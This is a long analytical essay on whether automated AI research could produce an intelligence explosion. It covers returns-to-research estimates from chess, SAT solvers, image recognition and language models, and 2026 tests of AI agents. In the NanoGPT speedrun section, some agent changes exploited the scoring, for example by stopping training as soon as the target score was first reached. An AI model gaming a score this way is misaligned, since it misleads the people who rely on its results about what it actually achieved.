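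The index also converts capability into training computation, whereas the feedback loop in which AI does the research depends on how many copies of the AI can run. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI estimate that a developer can cut the computation for running a model about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more computation to train it. If that trade-off held throughout, a sixfold gain in training efficiency would allow between 2.4 and 6 times as many copies of equal quality, and the corresponding r of 1.6 would fall to between 0.8 and 1.6. This calculation covers the number of copies a laboratory can run at a given quality, but not how many extra copies would be equivalent to an increase in quality.

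### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the need for such a rate. He treats research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and humans must do the rest. Capability means the share α. Efficiency means how much work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can handle. The human staff L and the computing power are fixed, and X is the AI labour that the computing power supplies, measured in human researchers. Two ceilings then limit total research capacity R:

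R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. Research capacity has two limits. The first is the total workforce. If the chips supply ten times as much labour as the human staff, capacity can't rise more than elevenfold, however able the AI is. The second comes from the tasks left to humans. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited copies raise capacity at most about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

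Both ceilings have to rise quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises, and μ the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, when AI technology improves by 1%. The two conditions are:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first ratio, r_E, is the familiar r applied to the cost of running AI. The second, r_C, is new. The smaller of the two determines what happens in the long run, so a high r_C cannot make up for a low r_E.

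The effect of leaving new abilities out of measured returns depends on the model. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings 0.8 doublings of efficiency, plus the ability to do new tasks, which Eth and Davidson would value at another 0.8. They would add the two to get 1.6 and predict acceleration. Tadepalli's r_E counts only the efficiency gains, so it stays at 0.8 and progress eventually slows down. They disagree about whether an AI that can do more kinds of work needs more copies to do it. In Tadepalli's model it does, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks. The conditions for acceleration concern the long run, so new abilities could still speed research up considerably for a while.

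Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth of laboratory staff, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the falling cost of running open models. Pre-training efficiency, image recognition, and the part of algorithmic progress that does not depend on scale get a sixth each. The estimate therefore directly includes a narrow field, image recognition. The table shows r_E recalculated with some of his choices changed.

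| Change | r_E |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 |
| Without the image-recognition estimate | 1.07 |
| Without the scale-independent estimate | 1.26 |
| Running costs alone | 1.36 |
| Effort as Ho and Whitfill's blend of staff and computing power | 0.80 |

Removing image recognition leaves the average unchanged because its rate is the same. The choice of what to count as effort matters more because it moves r_E across the threshold.

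To estimate r_C, Tadepalli needed to know how fast the share of research that AI can do is growing. Nobody observes this, so he used METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model can do every task shorter than its horizon, and research hours fall off with task length in a Pareto (power-law) tail, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. His central fit puts that fraction at 60%. The horizon has recently grown at 1.93 a year, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. These inputs give an r_C of about 3.5.

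The tail fit is the weakest step. It uses 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, so it includes no data on research projects that last weeks. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four cuts the fraction from 60% to about 30% and lowers r_C to about 1.4. The tasks also come from a test suite with clear goals and automatic scoring, and task length may not predict well which parts of research are hard for AI.

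Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85% and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident in two other results. Efficiency had the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws, and knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

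Estimates from chess engines and SAT solvers provide evidence about r_E, the likely bottleneck in this model, but not about r_C, because a chess engine never takes over new tasks from its developers. A chess value below 1 would be enough to rule out sustained acceleration if it carried over to language models, but a value above 1 would leave the condition on r_C unresolved.

The model does not solve the problem of quality, however. Tadepalli counts better performance on a task that AI can already do as an efficiency gain, so he still assumes that, within each task, excellent work equals a larger amount of adequate work. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, which seems fair for writing code but less so for deciding what to investigate. His efficiency data measure the cost of reaching fixed scores, so they cannot show how much better the best work has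 become. He also says the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. If such judgement is worth many copies, the true r_E is higher than 1.07.

In the model, AI also never takes over all the tasks. If it did, the second ceiling would disappear and the only remaining condition would be r_E > 1, which forecasters already apply to the narrow values. A forecast that starts from full automation therefore assumes that r_C sets no limit.

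## Fast-growing research effort and the limits of efficiency

All the estimates of r come from fields where research effort grew over years or decades and where efficiency still had room to improve. If AI systems take over the research, effort could rise a thousandfold in months, and efficiency could then improve more than it has in any of these fields. Nobody has tested the Jones law under either condition.

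### How fast effort has grown

Figures that Erdil and colleagues published for another purpose give the growth of research effort in four of the narrow fields. Their simple estimate of r is a field's efficiency growth divided by its effort growth, so dividing efficiency growth by r gives effort growth. In image recognition, efficiency grew at a natural-log rate of 0.92 a year and r was 1.45, so effort, measured by the number of authors, grew at about 0.64 a year. For chess, they report the growth in tests directly. The last row is for the blend of staff and computing power at OpenAI.

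| Field | Growth of effort a year (log rate) | Years per doubling | Total growth over the years studied | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 0.07 | 9.5 | 4-fold in 20 years | 95 |
| SAT solvers | 0.08 | 8.3 | 6-fold in 21 years | 83 |
| Chess | 0.23 | 3.0 | 13-fold in 11 years | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.5 | 6-fold in 4 years | 15 |
| Image recognition | 0.64 | 1.1 | nearly 600-fold in 10 years | 11 |
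| OpenAI | 1.15 | 0.6 | about 30-fold in 3 years | 6 |

Image recognition is the only narrow field where research effort has already grown close to a thousandfold. That growth took a decade, though, and the count of papers probably overstates it. The count includes only papers on both computer vision and deep learning, so a vision researcher who took up neural networks in 2015 appears as a new researcher. If the true growth rate was half as high, the simple estimate of r would be twice as high, at about 2.9.

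### What a thousandfold increase would do

In the Jones law, the speed of progress is proportional to I^λ, where I is research effort, so a thousandfold rise in effort multiplies the speed by 1000^λ. That makes progress about 15 times faster with chess's λ of 0.39, and about 17,000 times faster with the median λ for image recognition, 1.41. The 90% interval for the image-recognition λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, which gives a multiplier between about 7 and about a billion billion.

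Knowing r does little to narrow down how fast efficiency would grow. Suppose r is 1.44 and efficiency is doubling every nine months when effort jumps a thousandfold. From then on AI does the research, so effort rises in proportion to efficiency. With λ at 0.39, the next doubling takes 18 days and ten doublings take about four months. With λ at 1.41, the next doubling takes 23 minutes and ten take about an hour and a half. Both cases have the same r, but the second is absurd because no laboratory could train a large model in that time.

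r determines how much efficiency a field can gain from a single jump in effort. If a project multiplies its effort by a thousand and keeps it there, progress speeds up and then slows as improvements get harder to find. Efficiency growth returns to its original rate once efficiency has risen 1000^r-fold, which is about 300-fold for chess and about 20,000-fold for image recognition. How long this takes depends on λ.

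### Why steady growth gives only the ratio

Taking logarithms of the Jones law makes the difficulty easier to see:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

If efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, the changes in the β term and the λ term cancel every year. The data then determine only the ratio λ/β, so any pair of exponents with that ratio fits equally well. For image recognition, these pairs include λ = 0.39 with β = 0.27, λ = 1.41 with β = 0.97, and λ = 10 with β = 6.9.

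Real data are never perfectly smooth, so some information about the separate exponents usually survives. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the effective number of observations for telling λ from β is the actual number multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation between ln A and ln I. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the observations, and 0.99 leaves 2%, so more years of smooth growth help very little. A field needs a period in which effort changes sharply without a matching change in efficiency. Among the five fields, only Stockfish's test counts have shown enough of this variation.

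The same problem is worse in language-model research, because the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs assumes steady growth. That estimate can provide some evidence about r but none about λ.

### What forecasters assume instead

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI system that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They assume this figure, but a rough calculation supports it. If each human-equivalent needs 10^15 operations a second, a laboratory with enough chips for 10^21 could run about a million of them, or a thousand for each of a thousand staff.

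Davidson and Houlden then ask how much faster software progress would become. Five AI researchers' direct estimates averaged about 10-fold, while their separate estimates for each source of speed-up implied about 28-fold. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, and the scenario's forecasters derived a 21-fold speed-up from this. Davidson and Houlden also use a formula that separates the 30 copies from the 30-fold gain in thinking speed. They apply λ = 0.6 only to the copies, because only the copies get in one another's way, and give thinking half the weight in research because experiments need compute. This gives a 15-fold speed-up. They settle on a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

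If the whole 900-fold increase counted as ordinary effort, that range would correspond to an exponent (λ) between about 0.1 and 0.5. The chess exponent would give a 14-fold increase, which is within the range, while the image-recognition median would give about 15,000-fold. This favours the chess value, but the researchers were guessing about something none of them had seen, and the chess exponent describes computer tests rather than thinking.

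In its simulations, Forethought draws r and the exponent on labour, λ, independently, rather than drawing λ and β and computing r as λ divided by β. Forethought defends this choice on the ground that the evidence is about r. If λ is high, β has to be high too, or the pair would contradict the observed growth rates. The defence seems right for steady growth. It also means that historical data constrain r, while λ is a guess, and Forethought writes that it knows of no good evidence for its λ of 0.6.

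### A limit on how much can happen at once

Under the Jones law, progress can become arbitrarily fast for any value of λ if enough researchers work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. Engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and no number of extra engineers using today's tools could fit those rounds into ten minutes.

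Ho and Whitfill describe an equation that Trammell proposed to deal with this. In the notation of the Jones law, one way to write it is:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

E = [γR^ρ + (1−γ)A^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

R is raw research effort and E is the part that researchers can use productively. E follows the CES function from the discussion of compute, with the level of software in place of experiments. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a thousandfold rise in R again multiplies E by only 4.9. Progress then becomes 1.9 times faster with chess's λ, compared with 15 times without the limit, and about 9 times faster with the image-recognition λ, compared with 17,000. The limit makes uncertainty about λ matter much less, but it adds a new unknown, ρ, which nobody has estimated.

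This limit rises as software improves. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R and A rise together, E rises in proportion to both, and r > 1 is still the condition for acceleration. In his 2026 article, Trammell drops the assumption that the limit keeps pace and instead makes effective research depend on whichever is scarcer, raw research inputs or "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

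Let φ be the percentage by which the limit rises when A rises by 1%, and suppose raw research input is proportional to A.

- If φ is 1 or more, the limit never holds progress back for long, and r > 1 decides the matter as before.
- If φ is below 1 but above 1/r, progress still accelerates, more slowly.
- If φ equals 1/r, growth settles at a constant rate, and below that it fades.

An r of 1.44 would therefore require a φ above 0.69, and SAT's 3.54 would require one above 0.28. Chess's 0.83 is too low whatever φ is. Similarly, Trammell's model rules out an explosion if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, but if they have improved faster, the answer depends on φ, which has yet to be measured.

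Trammell gives two reasons to expect a limit in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making any single one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans and learn from one another's results. AI researchers may be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs, and Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

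Chess research has a fitted λ of only 0.39, even though it should be unusually easy to divide, since each test on Fishtest consists of short, independent games. A training run for a large language model has far more steps that must happen in order, so it would be surprising if language-model research were easier to speed up just by adding researchers. Faster thinking would not necessarily face the same limit, and better judgement about what to try might avoid it entirely.

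Trammell proposes measuring these effects by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. Keeping the starting point and duration constant would let researchers separate crowding from growing difficulty, which they cannot do with data from steady historical growth.

### How far away the ceiling might be

Efficiency must have an upper limit. As Forethought notes, no software will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Forethought estimates that efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching the limit, and this estimate has two parts.

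The first part compares AI training with human learning. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that learning takes about 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes that a laboratory trains the first AI able to automate research with 10^28 operations, and that this AI does as much research per operation as a human expert. Its training would then be 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. Because both numbers are very uncertain, Forethought widens the gap to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

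The second part asks how far human learning itself is from the best possible.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3 to 10 |
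| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 10^14, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because it suspects that some of the gains overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16.

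The estimate for the largest item, more data, is based on the Chinchilla result, which suggests training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections and takes in about 10^9 data points in 30 years, so by that standard it has far too little data. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, as Forethought acknowledges. The low end of the overall estimate also depends on every item being worth at least a factor of three. If the six items whose ranges start at 3 gave no gain, the lower bound would fall from 6 orders of magnitude to about 3.

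Counting only one lifetime of learning leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth and may account for much of its ability. The human genome holds at most about a billion bits, so evolution cannot have stored much detailed knowledge there. But it could have found a very good learning procedure, and an AI laboratory would have to use compute to find an equivalent.

Even the low end far exceeds the gains measured so far. Over the periods studied, linear programming software became 9 times more efficient, Atari programs about 20 times, Stockfish a few hundred times and image recognition about 10,000 times. The 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 is the largest in the sources for r, but is still well short of a millionfold. Forethought cites this lack of precedent as a reason for scepticism. A forecast that keeps r constant for six or more orders of magnitude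 therefore extends it far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.

Forethought's figures describe how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. Forethought thinks there could be much less room to cut the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, since no one could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. Most estimates from narrow software fields measure these compute savings, which could reach a limit while there was still considerable room to make models more capable with the same compute.

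### How returns fall as software nears its limit

In Forethought's model, r drops by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the exponent on research labour after allowing for compute. Progress therefore accelerates while r is above 1 and slows once r falls below 1. If r starts at a value r₀ above 1, progress accelerates for a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the start and the ceiling.

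| Starting r | Fraction of the distance that accelerates | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away | Ceiling 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | none | none | none |
| 1.08 (linear programming) | 7% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 (Forethought's median) | 17% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1.44 (image recognition) | 31% | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 3.54 (SAT solvers) | 72% | 4.3 | 11.5 |

The last two columns give orders of magnitude of progress before the slowdown begins. The table uses the narrow-field values without reducing them for fixed compute. With Forethought's median inputs (a ceiling 44 doublings away and a p of 0.3), progress peaks after seven or eight doublings at only about 17% above its starting speed, so most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold boost.

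The same assumption lowers the starting value of r, which Forethought estimated at 1.7 before allowing for the ceiling. Forethought takes the ceiling to be about 10 orders of magnitude away, so it subtracts 0.17 for each order of magnitude that algorithms are likely to gain before full automation, which gives 1.2 for about 2030. Its reason is that most technologies have steeper diminishing returns than software, so software may come to resemble them. That is plausible, but the linear decline is a simplification, and Forethought says it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

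Ord instead describes logistic growth, an S-curve in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling a process has used up. A process at a thousandth of its ceiling has lost 0.1% of its growth rate, and at a tenth it has lost 10%. If the ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away, the slowdown would be too small to notice for the first nine. In Forethought's version, the slowdown starts with the first doubling. The two versions imply very different intelligence explosions, but they would be hard to distinguish using data from a field far below its ceiling.

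The form of the law is uncertain even without a ceiling. Ord points out that if dA/dt equals A × log A, progress accelerates forever but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Around A = 1,000, this curve looks just like a power law with an exponent of 1.14, but by A = 1,000,000 the matching exponent has fallen to 1.07. A forecaster who fitted the power law early would wrongly predict that progress becomes infinite at a finite date.

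### Half the algorithms barely improve

Values of r come from fields where software improved. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at a broader sample. They had noticed that advisers to the American president claimed in 2010 that algorithms had often outpaced hardware, but based the claim on linear solvers alone. So they took 113 problems from 57 textbooks and traced every published method for solving each one exactly. The problems included sorting a list and finding the shortest path between two points. They call the methods for one problem an algorithm family, and they counted a new method as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

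Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on very large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced a method whose cost grew exponentially with one whose cost did not. For the 110 families they could compare:

| Size of problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
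| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress also came in large, infrequent improvements. The average algorithm family had fewer than one and a half improvements after its first algorithm. Finding the best way to arrange a search tree took exponential time until 1971, when Donald Knuth cut it to time proportional to the cube of the problem's size. The same year, Hu and Tucker found a much faster method, which was still the fastest exact one by this measure fifty years later. Measured progress on this problem is therefore very fast when averaged over its whole history but zero from 1972 onward.

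The survey can't be used to estimate r for any family, because Sherry and Thompson did not measure research effort. They suggest that stagnant families may already have the best possible algorithm, may have attracted little attention, or may remain intractable. Only the first explanation involves a ceiling. If hardly anyone worked on a problem, its lack of progress is not evidence about the returns to effort. Still, Sherry and Thompson warn that a few case studies are unlikely to represent algorithms as a whole.

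Their measure also suits textbook algorithms better than the programs discussed here. They leave out computer chess because it has no verifiably correct answers. A SAT solver can solve many more practical problems than its predecessor with the same worst case, so this kind of survey would miss most of the improvement. Language modeling is even further from being an exact problem with a provably best method.

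### What mature fields can say about younger ones

If r falls as software approaches its limit, a field near its limit will have a lower r than one that has just begun. With Forethought's straight-line decline, a field that started at image recognition's 1.44 would reach chess's 0.83 a little over 40% of the way to its limit. Chess and image recognition could then be at different points on the same curve, and a low r for chess would be compatible with a high r for language models.

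The other fields don't support this reading. Linear programming and SAT solving are both mature, yet their central values are 1.08 and 3.54, and neither is below chess. The SAT figure is weak evidence, though, and the fields differ in too many other ways for five values to reveal an effect of age. Nobody has shown how close Stockfish or any commercial solver is to its limit. Mathematicians can prove that no faster method exists for some textbook problems, but for practical solvers the only evidence of a limit is slowing progress, which also occurs when ideas get harder to find far below any limit.

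A long series could show whether difficulty itself changes as a program ages. Erdil and colleagues fitted one β to all eleven years of Stockfish's history. If r falls as software nears a ceiling, as Forethought assumes, and λ stays the same, β should be higher in the later years. Splitting the series would test this, though Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020 would complicate the result. By the fitted law, progress was slowing before then. Much of that slowdown came from the limits of the handwritten evaluation, which the network soon overtook, but it could reasonably have been mistaken for an approaching ceiling.

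## Tests of AI agents on scored tasks and on open-ended research

Developers score every change to Stockfish by playing test games, but much of the work at an AI company has no such score. In 2026 several groups gave research problems to AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own. The agents did well on problems with a fixed score and badly on two questions without one. If that difference lasts, a value of r estimated from chess or SAT solving applies at most to the part of AI research that has a fixed score.

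### The budget at which agents and people are level

METR (2026) proposes to measure an agent by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

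METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 use each record's code to estimate the hours spent on it. Those estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, and METR multiplied them by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors' own figures. The result is about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this figure highly uncertain, and it leaves out most of the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed.

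Six models then worked alone, starting from a March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips, and METR spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but some of the gains from the best two models remained.

| Model | Speedup that held up | Horizon if people pay $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
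|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At the middle price, $10,000 spent on people would have bought a speedup of about 4%. The horizons change so much with the assumed price that the dollar figures mean little by themselves, but the speedups are small whatever price is assumed.

The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge, but they accounted for only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code and described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes exploited the scoring, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

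Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR suspects that its setup wasted computing power, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the final speedup, because the agents had run short of good ideas. A human contributor said the same of people: "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Being limited by ideas is less surprising for a model that trains in under two minutes than it would be for GPT-6. The tested models are also no longer the best. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test omits Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

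### What the speedrun records imply about r

Human work on the speedrun provides a small data set on research returns in language-model training. METR found that a 1% gain took about the same amount of labour as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones law, this means that β is close to zero, so r, which equals λ/β, would have no upper limit.

METR doubts that the cost of a 1% gain would stay flat over a wider range, and the earlier records support this. Before January 2025, a 1% gain cost about $200. In the later period, the typical program trained about six times as fast as before and a 1% gain cost about twelve times as much, which puts β near 1.4. If λ is 1, r is about 0.7.

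That figure has a problem too, because most of the early records imported known techniques and the $200 leaves out the work of whoever invented them. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as an imported one. If the switch from importing to inventing raised the cost eightfold, then difficulty raised it only about 1.6-fold, β falls to about 0.25 and r rises to about 4. So one small contest, with unusually good records, can support values of r from 0.7 upwards without limit. The author counts used for image recognition and SAT solvers also miss borrowed work, and nobody has interviewed the contributors in those fields.

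### Why one test shows a 52-fold speedup and another 1.5%

Anthropic runs the same test on each new model before release. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders cannot rerun the test.

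In a footnote Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and is not a real-world training speedup. The NanoGPT result shows how much the starting code matters. Model quality is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 52-fold and 1.5%, though Mythos Preview may well be better than Opus 4.8 at this work. People had already put some 1,600 hours of work into the speedrun code, whereas one person could make Anthropic's code four times as fast in a day. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy produced a gain between these two. His agent tried about 700 changes to the training code for a small language model over two days and kept about 20, which together made the model 11% faster to train.

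The comparison between Claude models still shows that agents have become much better at a fixed kind of problem, because the starting code stayed the same while the result improved about 17-fold in eleven months. A frontier laboratory's own training code is presumably more like the speedrun's code than the test's, since well-paid people have been optimising it for years.

### Low apples and high apples

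Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, using the analogy of a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot is cheap and quick, but it reaches only the lower branches. Its first run strips those branches, so a second run picks almost nothing, although plenty of apples still hang higher up.

Let h be the share of the apples within the robot's reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, which has nothing to do with the λ of the Jones law.) Let x_A and x_H be the money spent on agents and on humans, and s_A and s_H the rates at which that money finds unpicked apples. Then:

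apples remaining = h × e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−s_H x_H)

Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it can never reduce the second. Suppose that the robot reaches 30% of the apples and that a dollar spent on it searches ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. With search rates of 1 and 0.1 per thousand dollars, the shares picked are:

| Money spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
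|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $6,000 | 30% | 45% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

Agents and people have made equal progress after spending about $3,400 each, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. A sensible laboratory would switch from agents to people much earlier, at about $1,350, when another dollar spent on either would add the same amount of progress. Because the agents have found nearly all the easier gains by $3,000, a second agent adds almost nothing, while a second person adds nearly as much as the first.

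Cunningham and Shetty also connect the model to the Jones law. Human effort has a constant elasticity, meaning that each 1% of extra effort brings the same percentage gain, while the elasticity of agents' effort falls as they use up the improvements they can reach. An r estimated from human research would therefore not apply to agents until they could reach every branch. Efficiency alone would also not describe the state of a field, because two equally fast programs could offer an agent very different prospects depending on whether people or earlier agents had optimized them.

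New models reach higher, so in this picture progress from agents alone comes in steps. It sustains itself only if the apples each generation picks raise the next generation's reach by more than the previous increase. That depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach, which nobody has counted. Cunningham and Shetty describe this part of the model as a proof of concept. They also estimate agents' current reach inconsistently, putting the work that agents could do on frontier algorithms in March 2026 at about one week of professional labour in one part of their essay and about a month in another.

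The shape of the tree should differ between parts of model development. Cunningham and Shetty draw pre-training with most of its apples high up and hard to reach. Learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and takes a lot of computing, so an agent can't keep trying things until something helps. They expect agents to do better at elicitation, which means improving the prompts and surrounding software that get good work out of a finished model, because each attempt takes few resources. METR says the same of checking changes to post-training and to how efficiently finished models run. These are informed guesses, and the drawings are not based on measurements.

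If the guesses are right, they support the case for an explosion in one respect, because the threshold of r = 1 applies to the cost of running AI systems, which is one of the areas where agents can get quick answers. Chess engines and SAT solvers, where a test takes little compute and the score is clear, would then be fair comparisons for work on that cost but poor ones for pre-training, which supplies much of the gain in what models can do.

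### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked some of the original authors to review the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credit for experiments and full access to the web.

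The agents managed the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, add a day to the deadline and ask for clearer prose. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, although the literature reviews impressed them and they recognised the early hypotheses as similar to their own first approaches.

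Much of the damage came early, when the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small data sets, often synthetic or chosen by hand, and dropped them for something safer after a weak result. The agent working on personas had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The agents could also consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft. They answered the serious criticisms mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

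Computing power did not limit the research in these runs. Kirgis and colleagues think that several more weeks would probably have produced no better result. That fits poorly with the Jones law, in which enough weak researchers can always match a strong one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the design put the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions with their own method. The original work had taken its authors months. Some of the core team say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, a second run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, although it found realistic data to work with. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made forecasts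 in advance expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest models, partly because the company limits what Fable 5 will do on frontier AI research. Outside tests may therefore lag behind what laboratories see internally.

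The AI reviewers may matter more than the rejected papers. They found many of the faults that the human experts found. If they can tell good research from bad, a laboratory could use their verdicts to train agents, and open-ended research would become more like a scored task. But the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so their rejections don't show that they would recognise a good one.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

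Companies have far better data on their own research than outsiders do, but no outsider has checked the figures they publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI adds that its computing power grew a great deal over the same period, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments came from the agents.

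If an agent's day of work were worth a person's, research labour would be about four times what the staff supply alone. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for computing power, and the same chips, research effort would be only about 1.6 times as large. An agent's day could be worth more than a person's, because agents read and type faster, or much less, because they need steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its activity figures.

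The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview allowed about four times as much output as working without AI, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The estimate from a METR survey was about twofold, and METR also cites a trial in which people did worse with AI than without it.

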